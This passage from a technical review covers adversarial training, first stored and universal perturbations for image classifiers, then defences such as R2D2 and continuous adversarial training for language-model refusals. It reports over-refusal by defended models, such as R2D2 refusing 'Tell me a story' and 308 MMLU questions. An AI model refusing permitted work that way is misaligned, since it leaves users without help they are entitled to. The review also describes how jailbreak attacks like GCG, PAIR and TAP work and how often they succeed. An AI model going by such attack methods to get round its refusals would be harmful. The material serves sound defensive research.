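| Image | Rise in loss | Best perturbation | Rise there | Rise at (8, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2δ₁ + δ₂ | (8, 8) | 24 | 24 |
| B | 2δ₁ − δ₂ | (8, −8) | 24 | 8 |
| C | −δ₁ + 2δ₂ | (−8, 8) | 24 | 8 |

The three losses add up to 3δ₁ + 2δ₂, so the best shared perturbation is (8, 8). It raises the loss by 13.3 on average, compared with 24 when each image is attacked separately. It is a decent starting point because it has the right sign at four of the six pixels.

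*Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) gives a short history of universal perturbations. The first method, from 2017, combined perturbations from attacks on individual images. A 2020 method maximised the average loss directly, one batch at a time, and most later work does the same. FGSM-UAP also updates its perturbations batch by batch, but does so while the model is still training.

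### The augmentation argument

With random crops and flips, a model trained on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs sees about 80 different views of each image. Pan and colleagues point out that shifting an image by even one pixel changes the gradient's sign pattern, so the momentum in FGSM-MEP adds up gradients from different inputs. They conclude that the stored perturbation is a universal perturbation for the image and its augmented copies, and that earlier researchers had misunderstood their own method.

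At least one earlier paper, *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019), had addressed this problem. Its method, ATTA, moves each stored perturbation to match the image's crop and flip, so that the perturbation keeps its effect between epochs. The argument also doesn't apply to Yang and colleagues' text method, which uses no crops or flips.

Without such alignment, the stored perturbation probably covers only a few recent views. Suppose the gradients of different views are unrelated and the step is 8. In the simple model used earlier for stale starts, each new visit halves what remains of older values, so the average push is 5.3 on the latest view, 2.7 on the one before and 1.3 on the one before that. Any wider effect must come from features that the views share.

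### The transfer test

To test their claim, Pan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and built up a stored perturbation for every training image, as FGSM-MEP does. They built up perturbations for the test images in the same way, but never trained the model on those images. After training, they measured accuracy on the original images and on augmented copies, each with no perturbation, uniform noise, an FGSM perturbation, a PGD perturbation or the stored perturbation. They computed the FGSM and PGD perturbations on the originals and added the same perturbations to the copies.

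Uniform noise made almost no difference. FGSM and PGD were strong attacks on the originals but lost much of their effect on the copies. The stored perturbations worked about equally well on both, and on the copies they were more effective than the transferred FGSM and PGD perturbations.

The equal effect on originals and copies is weak evidence, because training computed the stored perturbations on random crops and the original is just one more view. Even uniform noise affects both equally. The stored perturbations' advantage over FGSM and PGD on the copies is stronger evidence, but the comparison puts FGSM and PGD at a disadvantage, because Pan and colleagues apparently left the FGSM and PGD perturbations in place when the image underneath moved. A fairer test would shift and flip these perturbations together with the image. If they then kept most of their effect, the drop in the reported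 test would have come from misplacement, not from dependence on one image.

The test also doesn't add one image's stored perturbation to a different image. FGSM-UAP requires starting perturbations that work across images, and one that works on every crop of a ship image might not work on an image of a frog.

### Does FGSM-PGI align its starts?

The argument applies to FGSM-PGI only if its code leaves the stored perturbations unaligned. Jia and colleagues include no alignment step in their 2022 paper or 2023 follow-up, but it is unconfirmed whether the released code has one.

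If the code has no alignment, Pan and colleagues describe FGSM-MEP correctly. In that case, its success can't depend on a record of which pixels in an image were vulnerable, and sharing starting perturbations between similar images is a natural way to save memory.

If the code aligns its starts, each stored perturbation follows the content of its image, and the perturbations can be called universal only in a version built from the printed equations. Comparisons between FGSM-UAP and FGSM-PGI could also be unfair to FGSM-PGI if the reimplementation omitted the alignment. FGSM-UAP's own accuracy would be valid either way.

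### Three ways to share a start

The simplest version keeps one perturbation δ and one momentum array m for the whole dataset. For each batch, it does the following:

1. Add δ to every image and compute the signs g of the loss gradient there.
2. Make the adversarial examples from g and update the model on them, with the consistency penalty from FGSM-PGI.
3. Update the momentum: m ← μm + g, with μ = 0.3.
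4. Update the shared start: δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(m)).

The class-based version keeps a separate δ and m for each label, so it stores 10 perturbations for CIFAR-10, 100 for CIFAR-100 and 200 for Tiny ImageNet. Separating the classes is useful because a single universal perturbation attacks some classes much harder than others. *Class-Balanced Universal Perturbations for Adversarial Training* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2023) observes that such a perturbation tends to push most images towards the same wrong label. If that label is "frog", for example, the perturbation is a poor starting point for images of frogs.

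The feature-based version learns its own groups:

1. Run the clean image through the model and take the features from the next-to-last layer.
2. Feed the features to a small two-layer network whose first layer has one unit for each stored perturbation.
3. Use the perturbation whose unit has the highest output as the start.
4. Attack the image from that start, and update only that perturbation and its momentum.
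5. Train the small network to predict the image's class, so that its units respond to features that matter for classification.

Pan and colleagues use 50 groups for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 300 for Tiny ImageNet. The procedure does not ensure that the groups are equal in size.

All three versions use perturbations that are less specific to each image but more recently updated. With batches of 128, the single shared perturbation is updated 391 times per epoch, so it is one weight update old when the next batch uses it, while a per-image perturbation is about 391 weight updates old. On CIFAR-10, nearly every batch contains every class, so class perturbations are updated almost as often as the shared one. On CIFAR-100, a given class is missing from about 28% of batches, so its perturbation is slightly older on average.

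The printed equations cover one image at a time and don't specify how to combine the signs from a batch. The obvious choice is to average them, and then the momentum would affect the result. Older gradients can't outweigh the single signs in FGSM-MEP, but they can outweigh an average over 128 images, which can be close to zero. If the signs were random, older gradients would outweigh the newest batch at about one pixel in ten.

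Averaging would also make the shared start less stable than one might expect. Suppose 55% of all images have a positive gradient at some pixel. About one batch in eight would still have a negative majority there, and with a step of ε that batch could move the start by the full 8/255. The start would therefore depend mostly on the last few batches, much as in FGSM-BP, except that all images would share it.

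### A start that leaves the finished perturbation

The printed algorithm for the feature-based version differs from the earlier methods in another way. It measures the gradient at the start but adds the attack step to the clean image:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δᵢ, y))

For images B and C in the table above, adding a step of 8 to the shared start (8, 8) would give (8, 0) and (0, 8), and each loss would rise by 16. The printed rule gives (8, −8) and (−8, 8), and each loss rises by the full 24. With this rule, wrong values in the start therefore do no harm when the loss is linear. They can still point the attack in the wrong direction when the loss is curved, because the gradient at the start may differ from the gradient elsewhere.

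The finished perturbation changes every pixel by exactly ε, as in plain FGSM. The same was true of the random-start run by Wong and colleagues with a step of 16/255, which collapsed. FGSM-UAP avoids collapse in the reported results, but this doesn't show that a universal start is safer than noise, because the consistency penalty also prevents collapse with random starts.

Under this rule, the penalty also acts on a larger movement between the start and the finished example. If every pixel of the start is at the limit and unrelated to the new gradient, half of the pixels move by 2ε. The average squared movement is then 2ε², three times that for a step of ε from uniform noise.

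The finished training example does not include the starting perturbation, so the start can also exceed the perturbation limit while the example stays within it. Pan and colleagues tried universal perturbations of 8/255, 10/255, 12/255 and 16/255. Larger ones slightly improved accuracy under AutoAttack and had almost no effect on accuracy under PGD.

### Accuracy and storage

Pan and colleagues trained the models for 110 epochs. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at the best and last checkpoints, averaged over three runs. The FGSM-UAP models use both the consistency penalty and weight averaging.

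| Start | Stored for CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per image (FGSM-PGI) | 50,000 | 48.97% / 48.76% | 26.50% / 26.13% | 17.56% / 15.50% |
| One for all images | 1 | 48.67% / 48.45% | 26.50% / 25.98% | 18.07% / 17.54% |
| One per class | 10 | 48.77% / 48.74% | 26.48% / 26.18% | 18.33% / 18.33% |
| One per feature group | 50 | 49.18% / 49.19% | 26.63% / 26.24% | 18.56% / 18.56% |

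On CIFAR-10, the best-checkpoint scores are within about half a point of each other, and clean accuracy is between 79.28% and 79.76% for all four starts. On CIFAR-100, the robust accuracies are even closer, and clean accuracy is 1.3 to 1.8 points higher with the shared starts. For CIFAR-10, fifty perturbations and their momentum take about 1.2 megabytes, a thousandth of what FGSM-MEP needs.

Pan and colleagues attribute the feature-based version's results to its choice of a suitable perturbation for each image. Their sensitivity test gives little support for this, since changing the number of groups from 50 to 30 or 100 made almost no difference. Training with 50 random groups would show whether similarity between the images matters. The class-based start was barely better than the single one on CIFAR-10 and no better on CIFAR-100, so a universal perturbation's uneven strength across classes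 seems to matter little when an attack step follows.

The lead of the shared starts on Tiny ImageNet is unreliable. All twelve figures in the FGSM-PGI row (clean accuracy and five attacks at both checkpoints) are identical to those Jia and colleagues published for FGSM-MEP in 2022. Three new runs are very unlikely to average to the same digits, so the row was probably copied. The FGSM-UAP models use weight averaging, which the 2022 paper doesn't describe. When Jia and colleagues later added averaging and a weighted momentum to their per-image start, they got 18.33%, the same as the class-based version.

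The PGD training results also match the 2022 figures, so FGSM-UAP's small lead over PGD on CIFAR-10 (49.18% to 48.68%) is probably the lead of a model with weight averaging over one without it.

### The same starts in a common benchmark

Pan and Yao, who developed FGSM-UAP with a third researcher, later ran a fairer comparison, reimplementing all four methods in their benchmark and applying weight averaging to every model.

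| Start | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Peak memory, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per image (FGSM-PGI) | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% | 18.57 GB |
| One for all images | 49.44% | 25.84% | 18.90% | 4.58 GB |
| One per class | 49.55% | 25.85% | 19.19% | 4.60 GB |
| One per feature group | 49.73% | 25.95% | 19.10% | 4.60 GB |

The per-image start has the highest AutoAttack accuracy on every dataset, including Tiny ImageNet, where it came last in the 2024 results. It leads the best shared version by 0.16 points on CIFAR-10, 0.34 on CIFAR-100 and 0.36 on Tiny ImageNet. With three seeds per method, the CIFAR-10 gap could be due to chance. Because the per-image start leads on every dataset, it probably has a small real advantage, but it uses four times as much memory on Tiny ImageNet.

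The feature-based version is also slower. Pan and colleagues called the overhead of its extra forward pass negligible, but in the benchmark this version took 15% longer than the single shared start on CIFAR-10 and 19% longer on Tiny ImageNet.

### How much an image's own history is worth

Replacing the stored perturbation for each image with a single shared one lowers AutoAttack accuracy by about half a point on the CIFAR datasets and 0.65 points on Tiny ImageNet, so most of FGSM-PGI's robustness doesn't require a separate history for each image. Similarly, in Jia and colleagues' own results, FGSM-BP with its unmatched starts came within a point of FGSM-EP with its matched starts on both CIFAR datasets.

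An aligned per-image start might still do better. If the reimplemented FGSM-PGI doesn't shift its perturbations to match the crops, the half-point gap measures the value of a misaligned history, and alignment is central to ATTA's design.

It is also unclear whether the shared perturbation needs to be adversarial. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, a random start with the consistency penalty but no weight averaging reached 46.80% on CIFAR-10, 2.2 points below FGSM-MEP. Pan and colleagues ran FGSM-RS, which uses a random start without the penalty, and it peaked at 46.14% before collapsing to zero. They didn't combine a random start with both the penalty and averaging, as FGSM-UAP does. If that combination came close to 49%, the choice between noise, one shared perturbation and 50,000 separate ones would hardly matter at this perturbation limit.

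Training FGSM-UAP without the penalty would be just as informative. FGSM-BP, FGSM-EP and FGSM-MEP all stayed robust for 110 epochs without the penalty, but no published run shows whether training that starts from a universal perturbation would too.

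## Stored adversarial prompts in language-model training: R2D2

Starting from an earlier perturbation saves at most a few gradient steps for an image classifier, but finding one adversarial prompt for a language model can take 20 minutes, and starting from an old prompt can save most of that search. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) reused old prompts in a defence called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which keeps a pool of adversarial prompts throughout training and improves a few of them before each weight update. They took the idea from Free adversarial training, which carries perturbations from batch to batch.

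### Why searching over text takes longer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The attacker adds tokens to a harmful request to try to make the model comply when it would normally refuse. Unlike a pixel, which can move slightly in the direction of its gradient, a token can only be swapped for a different token, and the gradient predicts the effect of a swap poorly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 added tokens.

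R2D2 trains against greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a 2023 attack that uses gradients to pick candidate token swaps and then runs the model to test them. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) count 513 forward passes and one backward pass for each GCG step. A PGD step needs one of each, so a GCG step takes 257 times as many passes.

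Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on an A100 graphics card to find one adversarial prompt against a model with 7 billion parameters. Their training run used 4,000 such prompts, counting repeats. A full search for each would have taken 1,333 card-hours, but the whole run took 16 hours on eight cards, or 128 card-hours.

### The training loop

Each entry in the pool pairs a prompt with a target, which is the opening of a harmful reply that the attack tries to elicit. Training proceeds as follows:

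1. Fill the pool with 180 entries.
2. Draw eight entries at random.
3. Improve each of the eight prompts with five GCG steps against the current model, beginning from the stored text, and put the results back in the pool.
4. Update the model on the eight prompts and on a batch of ordinary conversations.
5. After every 50 updates, reset a random 20% of the pool, or 36 entries.
6. Stop after 500 updates.

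An entry comes up once every 22.5 updates on average, so its text is much less stale than a perturbation in FGSM-EP, which is reused after 391 updates on CIFAR-10. If training runs long enough, an entry lasts 250 updates on average before a reset. In that time it gets about 11 visits and accumulates about 56 search steps, although each visit runs only five.

Storage is negligible. At four bytes per token, 180 strings of 20 tokens take about 14 kilobytes, while FGSM-MEP needs 1.2 gigabytes for CIFAR-10.

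The model's loss has three parts:

away = −log(1 − p(target | prompt))

toward = −log p(refusal | prompt)

total = away + toward + fine-tuning loss

The away loss trains the model to make the target less likely. It is 2.30 when the model gives the target a probability of 90%, and 0.01 when the probability is 1%. On its own, this loss would allow any other reply, including nonsense or a harmful answer with a different opening, so the toward loss trains the model to give a fixed refusal. The fine-tuning loss, the usual one for predicting good replies in ordinary conversations, discourages the model from refusing everything.

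Xhonneux and colleagues tried the same away loss in their own method and could not get a model that was both robust and useful. This may be because the loss almost vanishes before the model fully resists the attack. If a target has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 80%, the probability of the whole string is only 1.2%, so the loss is already close to zero. They instead used log p(target | prompt) as the loss, which keeps falling as the target becomes less likely, and added a cutoff so that training would not keep lowering it indefinitely.

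### Robustness in the 2024 tests

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the base version of Mistral 7B, using the fine-tuning code of another model, Zephyr 7B. They tested the resulting model on HarmBench's 400 text requests. The table shows attack success rates, the percentage of attempts in which the model complied, so lower is better.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
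| GCG | 69.5% | 32.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoPrompt (also swaps tokens) | 60.5% | 15.3% | 5.5% |
| Jailbreak prompts written by people | 66.0% | 0.8% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN (evolves such prompts) | 75.0% | 0.5% | 17.0% |
| Few-shot (a second model writes prompts from examples) | 62.0% | 4.3% | 43.5% |
| PAIR (a second model revises prompts) | 58.8% | 9.3% | 48.0% |
| TAP (PAIR with a branching search) | 66.5% | 9.3% | 60.8% |

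GCG succeeded against R2D2 5.5% of the time (5.9% in the paper's text), the lowest rate for any model-level defence in the comparison. On the 200 standard requests, which involve neither copyrighted material nor an accompanying passage of text, GCG never succeeded against R2D2 but succeeded 90.5% of the time against Zephyr. Running GCG for more steps didn't help much, because the attack could not reach a low loss.

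R2D2 protects much less well against attacks in which a second language model writes fluent prompts. TAP, one such attack, succeeded almost as often against R2D2 as against Zephyr. Across all 16 attacks, the average success rate was 19% against R2D2, 63% against Zephyr and about 8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. Llama's developers had trained it against several rounds of manual attacks, which may explain why it resists a wider range of prompts. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need several different kinds of attack.

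R2D2 also did poorly on harmful requests that refer to a supplied passage of text. It complied with 48% of them even when they were undisguised, though Zephyr complied with 86%.

The comparison with Zephyr doesn't isolate the effect of the pool, because Zephyr had extra preference training for helpfulness that R2D2 skipped. Mazeika and colleagues also did not train a model with R2D2's losses on unaltered harmful requests. Xhonneux and colleagues ran such a control for one of their own methods on Gemma, a small Google model. Training with attacks lowered GCG's success rate by 52.5 percentage points, from 70% to 17.5%, while training without them lowered it by only 2.5 points.

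### Refusing harmless requests

R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of ten, compared with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct and 7.34 for Zephyr. Mazeika and colleagues took this as evidence that their training preserves general performance.

R2D2 did worse on a simpler test by Xhonneux and colleagues, who wrote 40 harmless requests as short commands, in the same style as the harmful ones in HarmBench. R2D2 answered only 42.5% of them and refused even "Tell me a story". But it answered polite requests for a story and for bomb-making instructions. The model had apparently learned to refuse this style of sentence as well as harmful content.

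Standard knowledge tests did not reveal the problem because they are usually run without the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's turn. R2D2 scored 61.7% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, slightly above Zephyr's 60.3%. With the template, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, while Zephyr refused none.

### The replacement rule and variety

Mazeika and colleagues reset part of the pool to make the prompts more diverse. ATTA also resets its stored perturbations, but all at once, so every image returns to a weak start. R2D2 resets only a fifth of the pool at a time, so it always has some well-developed prompts to train on.

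Nine resets take effect before the last update, so the run uses 180 + 9 × 36 = 504 separate search histories. About 13% of the original entries remain at the end. Without resets, training would follow the same 180 histories throughout, and the model might learn to refuse those particular strings. But Mazeika and colleagues don't report a run without resets, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

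Replacing entries in the pool adds variety only within one kind of attack. GCG still optimizes every new entry, so the pool never contains the fluent prompts that PAIR and TAP produce. New adversarial strings also would not vary the style of the requests, and Xhonneux and colleagues found that the model overfits to that style. A pool that mixed several attacks and request styles would address both weaknesses, but the slowest attack would then determine much of the training time.

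### Continuous perturbations in place of stored prompts

Most later work avoids the slow search by perturbing embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model first converts tokens. An attack can change these numbers by gradient steps just as it changes pixels, and the perturbed embeddings need not correspond to any real text. Yang and colleagues had already trained BERT this way, carrying over the signs from the previous epoch.

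Xhonneux and colleagues introduced two such methods for chat models, continuous adversarial training (CAT) and a variant called CAPO that needs no ordinary conversations. Both run ten gradient steps on each prompt's embeddings and limit how far each token's embedding may move. They compute perturbations for each batch and keep no pool. Xhonneux and colleagues describe R2D2's reuse of old attacks as a computation-saving trick that their faster attack makes unnecessary.

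Xhonneux and colleagues report that R2D2 takes 299 times as much computation as their method CAPO, and the same counts give a ratio of 708 for CAT. But they assumed 2,000 updates with 32 adversarial prompts each, based on R2D2's code repository, while the HarmBench paper gives 500 updates with eight. The paper's settings reduce the ratios to about 19 and 44. They also fit the reported training time of 16 hours better, since 2,000 of the 32-prompt updates would take about 109 hours on eight GPUs at the speed Xhonneux and colleagues measured.

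In tests on 40 requests, GCG succeeded on 5% and PAIR on 10% against Zephyr trained with CAT, compared with 0% and 60% against R2D2. Continuous training thus transferred better to PAIR, an attack unlike the one used in training. But it can cause excessive refusals. Phi-3-Mini, a smaller model, answered 97.5% of the harmless requests before CAT and 65% afterwards.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) perturbs the model's internal layers. Its strongest version, which also used embedding attacks, was more robust on average than R2D2 across five attacks and used about 1/36 as many GPU-hours.

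### Training methods from 2025 and 2026

The newer methods mostly keep this continuous attack and change something else. MixAT, from 2025, adds attacks on the text itself, including paraphrased requests, which is closer to the variety that R2D2 lacked. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) keeps the attack unchanged and gives more weight to the prompts with the highest loss. Adding this weighting to CAPO on Mistral 7B cut the average success rate of four attacks from 44.12% to 20.63%, and adding it to MixAT on Zephyr cut the rate from 1.25% to zero. The tests did not include PAIR or TAP.

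Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, address why robustness to perturbed embeddings should protect against real text. For a simplified model that performs linear regression, they prove an upper bound on the error under attack, and this bound falls as the embedding perturbations used in training get larger. They also add a penalty that evens out how strongly the embedding matrix stretches different directions. Their objective uses the worst perturbation for the current model and has no term linking it to an earlier perturbation.

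Prompt pools are still in use. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares a version of R2D2 with CAT and latent adversarial training (LAT) on language models that classify film reviews. This version adds newly found prompts to a pool and samples from it by loss and recency during training. The pool therefore supplies old examples to train on, much as MemLoss does for images, as well as starting points for new searches. The table gives GCG success rates.

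| Model | No defence | R2D2 version | CAT | LAT | Computation per step, R2D2 version relative to LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 58% | 8% | 2% | 22 times |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99% | 35% | 35% | 10% | 5 times |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 19% | 19% | 14% | 6 times |

LAT made all three models more robust than the pool did, and it took far less computation. He and colleagues note that the R2D2 version might improve with more training, but that would widen the gap in computation.

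Even in LAT, the eight-step attack accounts for about two thirds of the computation. He et al. reduce this by running the attack on a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed. This saved about 20% of the computation on Pythia, but GCG's success rate rose from 26% to 33%. They did not try starting from a stored perturbation and taking fewer steps.

Cutting the attack from ten steps to one would save 48% of CAT's computation and 75% of CAPO's, by Xhonneux and colleagues' counts. Starting from a perturbation saved earlier in training might make a one-step attack strong enough, as it does for images. Storing the perturbation for a 30-token prompt would take only about half a megabyte in a model with 4,096 numbers per embedding.

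But one step may be enough without a carried start. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with one-step CAPO, GCG succeeded on 3 of 40 requests (7.5%), compared with 7 (17.5%) after ten-step training. That is a difference of only four requests, and the one-step model's scores on the knowledge tests fell slightly more. One-step training showed no sign of catastrophic overfitting, but the standard CAPO run has only 360 updates. That is less than one epoch of CIFAR-10 training, and FGSM usually collapses around epoch 20 on CIFAR-10. A longer run would better test whether one-step training of language models needs a carefully chosen start.

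## How strong and how varied the training examples become

The quality and diversity of training examples can move in opposite directions, although papers on single-step training often credit a starting perturbation with improving "quality" or "diversity" as if the two always rose together. On the bent two-pixel surface from the first section, an attack that always ended at (8, −8) would raise the loss by the maximum of 33.6, but the model would train on the same example every time. An attack that alternated between (8, −8) and (8, 8) would produce more varied examples, but every second one would lower the loss by 1.6.

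### Two measures

Strength is the average rise in loss that the finished perturbation causes:

strength = E[ L(θ, x + δ, y) − L(θ, x, y) ]

A fair comparison of starting perturbations needs the same weights θ for all of them, because any attack raises the loss less on a more robust model.

For variety, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, compute two perturbations and take

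variety = 1 − cos(δ_a, δ_b)

which is 0 when the two point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. They compute both for the same image and the same weights, so only random noise can make the two differ. A zero start therefore has a variety of 0, and so would a carried start, because the store holds only one start for each image. To compare carried starts with random ones, the two perturbations have to come from visits in different epochs. The same formula applied to two different images measures variety between images.

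### A model with one coordinate

In a simple model of one coordinate, the gradient is positive with probability p at each visit to an image, independently of earlier visits, and the attack takes a step of ε and clips. The gradient is equally likely to be positive or negative at p = 0.5, and is positive on about 90% of visits at p = 0.9.

With a carried start, the perturbation soon takes only the values −ε, 0 and ε. A positive gradient moves it up one level, a negative gradient moves it down one, and clipping holds it at the ends. Let π₋, π₀ and π₊ be the shares of visits that end at each value. A visit ends at ε if the gradient is positive and the start was 0 or ε, and at −ε if the gradient is negative and the start was 0 or −ε:

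π₊ = p (π₀ + π₊)

π₋ = (1 − p)(π₀ + π₋)

The three shares add up to 1, which gives

π₊ = p²/D, π₀ = p(1 − p)/D, π₋ = (1 − p)²/D, where D = 1 − p(1 − p)

At p = 0.9 the shares are 0.890, 0.099 and 0.011. The mean perturbation is (0.890 − 0.011)ε = 0.88ε and the mean square is (0.890 + 0.011)ε² = 0.90ε². Subtracting the squared mean leaves a variance of 0.13ε².

With a random start, a positive gradient puts the coordinate at ε half the time and uniformly between 0 and ε the other half, so the mean is 0.75ε and the mean square is 0.67ε². A negative gradient gives the mirror image, so the mean square is 0.67ε² for every p, while the overall mean is 0.75(2p − 1)ε. At p = 0.9, the mean is 0.6ε and the variance is 0.31ε². At p = 0.5, both starts give a mean of zero and a mean square of 0.67ε², which is also the variance.

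When the loss is linear, a perturbation's strength is proportional to its average push, the distance it moves in the direction that raises the loss on the current visit. At p = 0.9, the average push is 0.90ε for the carried start and 0.75ε for the random one. With matched history, the carried start makes the perturbation a fifth stronger than the random start does and cuts its variance by more than half.

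A start taken from a different image behaves much more like noise. If the other images' gradients at this coordinate are positive as often as negative, the start is equally likely to be −ε, 0 or ε, regardless of the current image's gradient. At p = 0.9 the average push is 0.67ε and the variance is 0.38ε², so this start produces slightly weaker and slightly more varied examples than uniform noise does.

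The table extends the calculation to other methods at p = 0.9. The last column assumes that half of the image's coordinates tend to have positive gradients and half tend to have negative ones. The cosine between two widely separated visits is then the squared mean divided by the mean square.

| Start | Average push | Mean square | Variance | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (plain FGSM) | 1.00ε | 1.00ε² | 0.36ε² | 0.36 |
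| Uniform noise | 0.75ε | 0.67ε² | 0.31ε² | 0.46 |
| Wider noise, no clipping (N-FGSM) | 1.00ε | 2.33ε² | 1.69ε² | 0.73 |
| Same image's last perturbation | 0.90ε | 0.90ε² | 0.13ε² | 0.14 |
| The same with a step of ε/2, as in ATTA | 0.85ε | 0.91ε² | 0.04ε² | 0.04 |
| Another image's perturbation | 0.67ε | 0.67ε² | 0.38ε² | 0.57 |
| Batch momentum (approximate) | 0.82ε | 0.73ε² | 0.30ε² | 0.41 |

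Plain FGSM's perturbations have a larger variance than uniform noise only because they are longer, and cosine similarity does not depend on length. ATTA's shorter step makes an example's perturbations almost identical from one visit to the next, so its periodic resets would therefore add variety.

Starting from the previous batch's perturbations, as FGSM-BP does, makes the examples in successive batches more alike, a drawback that isn't in the table. On average, half of the old perturbation survives the new step, so an image's perturbation has a cosine of 0.5 with the perturbation of the image that supplied its start. The cosine is 0 for two unrelated images under random noise. FGSM-BP may still add a little variety between visits to the same image.

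### Where training departs from the model

Plain FGSM is among the strongest attacks according to the model, but training with it collapses soonest. The model leaves out the curvature that makes a single gradient step unreliable.

Gradient signs in training are not independent either. Each weight update lowers the loss at the perturbation just used, which may reverse the gradient there by the next visit. A p of 0.9 means the signs on two visits agree 82% of the time, within the 77% to 97% range that Yang and colleagues measured for text. Image gradients may persist less. At the same agreement, the earlier staleness model gives a push of 0.85ε instead of 0.90ε because it allows a coordinate's usual sign to change over time. Crops and flips matter more than this difference. If a method doesn't align its stored perturbations with them, the row for another image's perturbation describes it better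 than the row for the image's own.

Two experiments by Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli provide a partial check. The researchers replaced uniform noise with a start that randomly sets each pixel's perturbation to −ε or ε. Under the model, this start with a step of 1.5ε has a push of 0.75ε, the same as uniform noise with a step of ε. On CIFAR-10, the best checkpoints of the two reached almost the same accuracy under PGD-50 with ten restarts, 42.72% and 42.69%.

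On MNIST, however, the model fails badly. Starting at −ε or ε and then taking a step of ε produces the same final values as R+FGSM, in the same proportions, so under the model both methods have equal strength and variety. Yet over five seeds, R+FGSM averaged 31.83% and the other method 80.64%. The methods differ only in where the attack computes its gradient, which is ε/2 away from the image in R+FGSM and ε away in the other, so no model based only on the finished perturbations can explain the gap.

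### What attack success measures

Jia and colleagues argued for starts carried over from earlier in training because they produce stronger training examples. Their evidence was that attack success, the share of training examples that fool the current model, dropped sharply when FGSM and FGSM-RS collapsed. But a collapse is defined partly by the model resisting the training attack, so the drop shows when the collapse happened without explaining why.

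Attack success is also a poor way to compare starts across healthy models, because a better defence lowers it. The same FGSM attack has a success rate of 26% against the FGSM-RS model and 20% against the FGSM-MEP model, calculated from the CIFAR-10 test results in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* with the formula that Jia and colleagues use to weight the momentum in FGSM-WMEP. The lower rate reflects a more robust model and doesn't show which start makes stronger training examples.

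A perturbation can be long without being strong. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli made FGSM-RS perturbations with different step sizes, then stretched each one to the length of a plain FGSM perturbation. A short step leaves the perturbation pointing mostly along the random starting noise, and a long step turns it towards the gradient. The table gives accuracy under PGD-50 with ten restarts at the best and last checkpoints.

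| Step before stretching | Limit 8/255 | Limit 12/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25ε | 34.05% / 34.23% | 19.15% / 19.19% |
| 0.5ε | 40.94% / 36.36% | 25.02% / 18.96% |
| 0.75ε | 43.80% / 36.40% | 30.11% / 0.04% |
| ε | 45.35% / 10.09% | 29.69% / 0.00% |
| Plain FGSM | 40.46% / 0.00% | 25.09% / 0.00% |

Among perturbations of equal length, those closer in direction to the gradient usually produced a better best checkpoint, but they also caused training to collapse. With a perturbation limit of 12/255, training collapsed at a shorter step length than with a limit of 8/255. This suggests that length alone does not determine whether training collapses.

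### The spread of losses

*Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* sorts the training examples of FGSM-RS and FGSM-MEP into eleven groups by their loss. Under FGSM-RS, most losses began between 1 and 3.5, and the group below 0.5 grew until the model collapsed. Under FGSM-MEP, most losses stayed between 1.5 and 3.0. The paper attributes this concentration mainly to FGSM-MEP's starting perturbation, which it says makes the examples more diverse.

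The losses show that FGSM-MEP kept its examples from becoming too easy, but they don't show that the perturbations differed more. Similar losses can come from identical perturbations or from very different ones. On the two-pixel surface, for example, (8, 0) and (−8, 8) point in nearly opposite directions but raise the loss by 16 and 17.6. The consistency penalty also affects losses, and the FGSM-MEP run appears to include it, since its PGD-10 accuracy of 55.26% is close to the 55.18% that Jia and colleagues got with the penalty.

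The paper also reports that its full method, which uses batch momentum, concentrates almost all losses between 2 and 2.5 late in training. Softened labels are enough to explain this, because they would bring losses near 2 with any starting perturbation. In the recommended setting, the labels end up giving the correct class a probability of only 15% and each of the other nine classes about 9.4%. A model that matches these labels exactly has a loss of 2.29 measured against them and 1.90 measured against the original labels.

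Another experiment in the paper is more useful because it changes the losses but keeps the random start. It trains a model with FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 and leaves out examples whose loss falls outside a chosen range.

| Losses kept | Examples left (approximate) | PGD-10 accuracy, best / last |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 43.25% / 1.23% |
| Below 4.5 | 49,500 | 44.27% / 43.71% |
| Below 3 | 31,000 | 33.21% / 33.21% |
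| Above 0.5 | 40,000 | 43.79% / 4.77% |
| Between 1 and 4 | 30,000 | 47.00% / 45.88% |
| Above 1.5 | 25,000 | 50.93% / 50.83% |
| Above 2 | 14,000 | 45.04% / 43.52% |

Dropping the half of the examples with the lowest losses prevented the collapse and added 7.7 points at the best checkpoint. The noise came from the same distribution in every run, so more varied starts can't be the cause. However, dropping only the 1% of examples with the highest losses also prevented the collapse, so the benefit doesn't come simply from training on stronger examples. A high loss may also mean that the image is hard to classify regardless of the perturbation.

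### Variety between visits and between images

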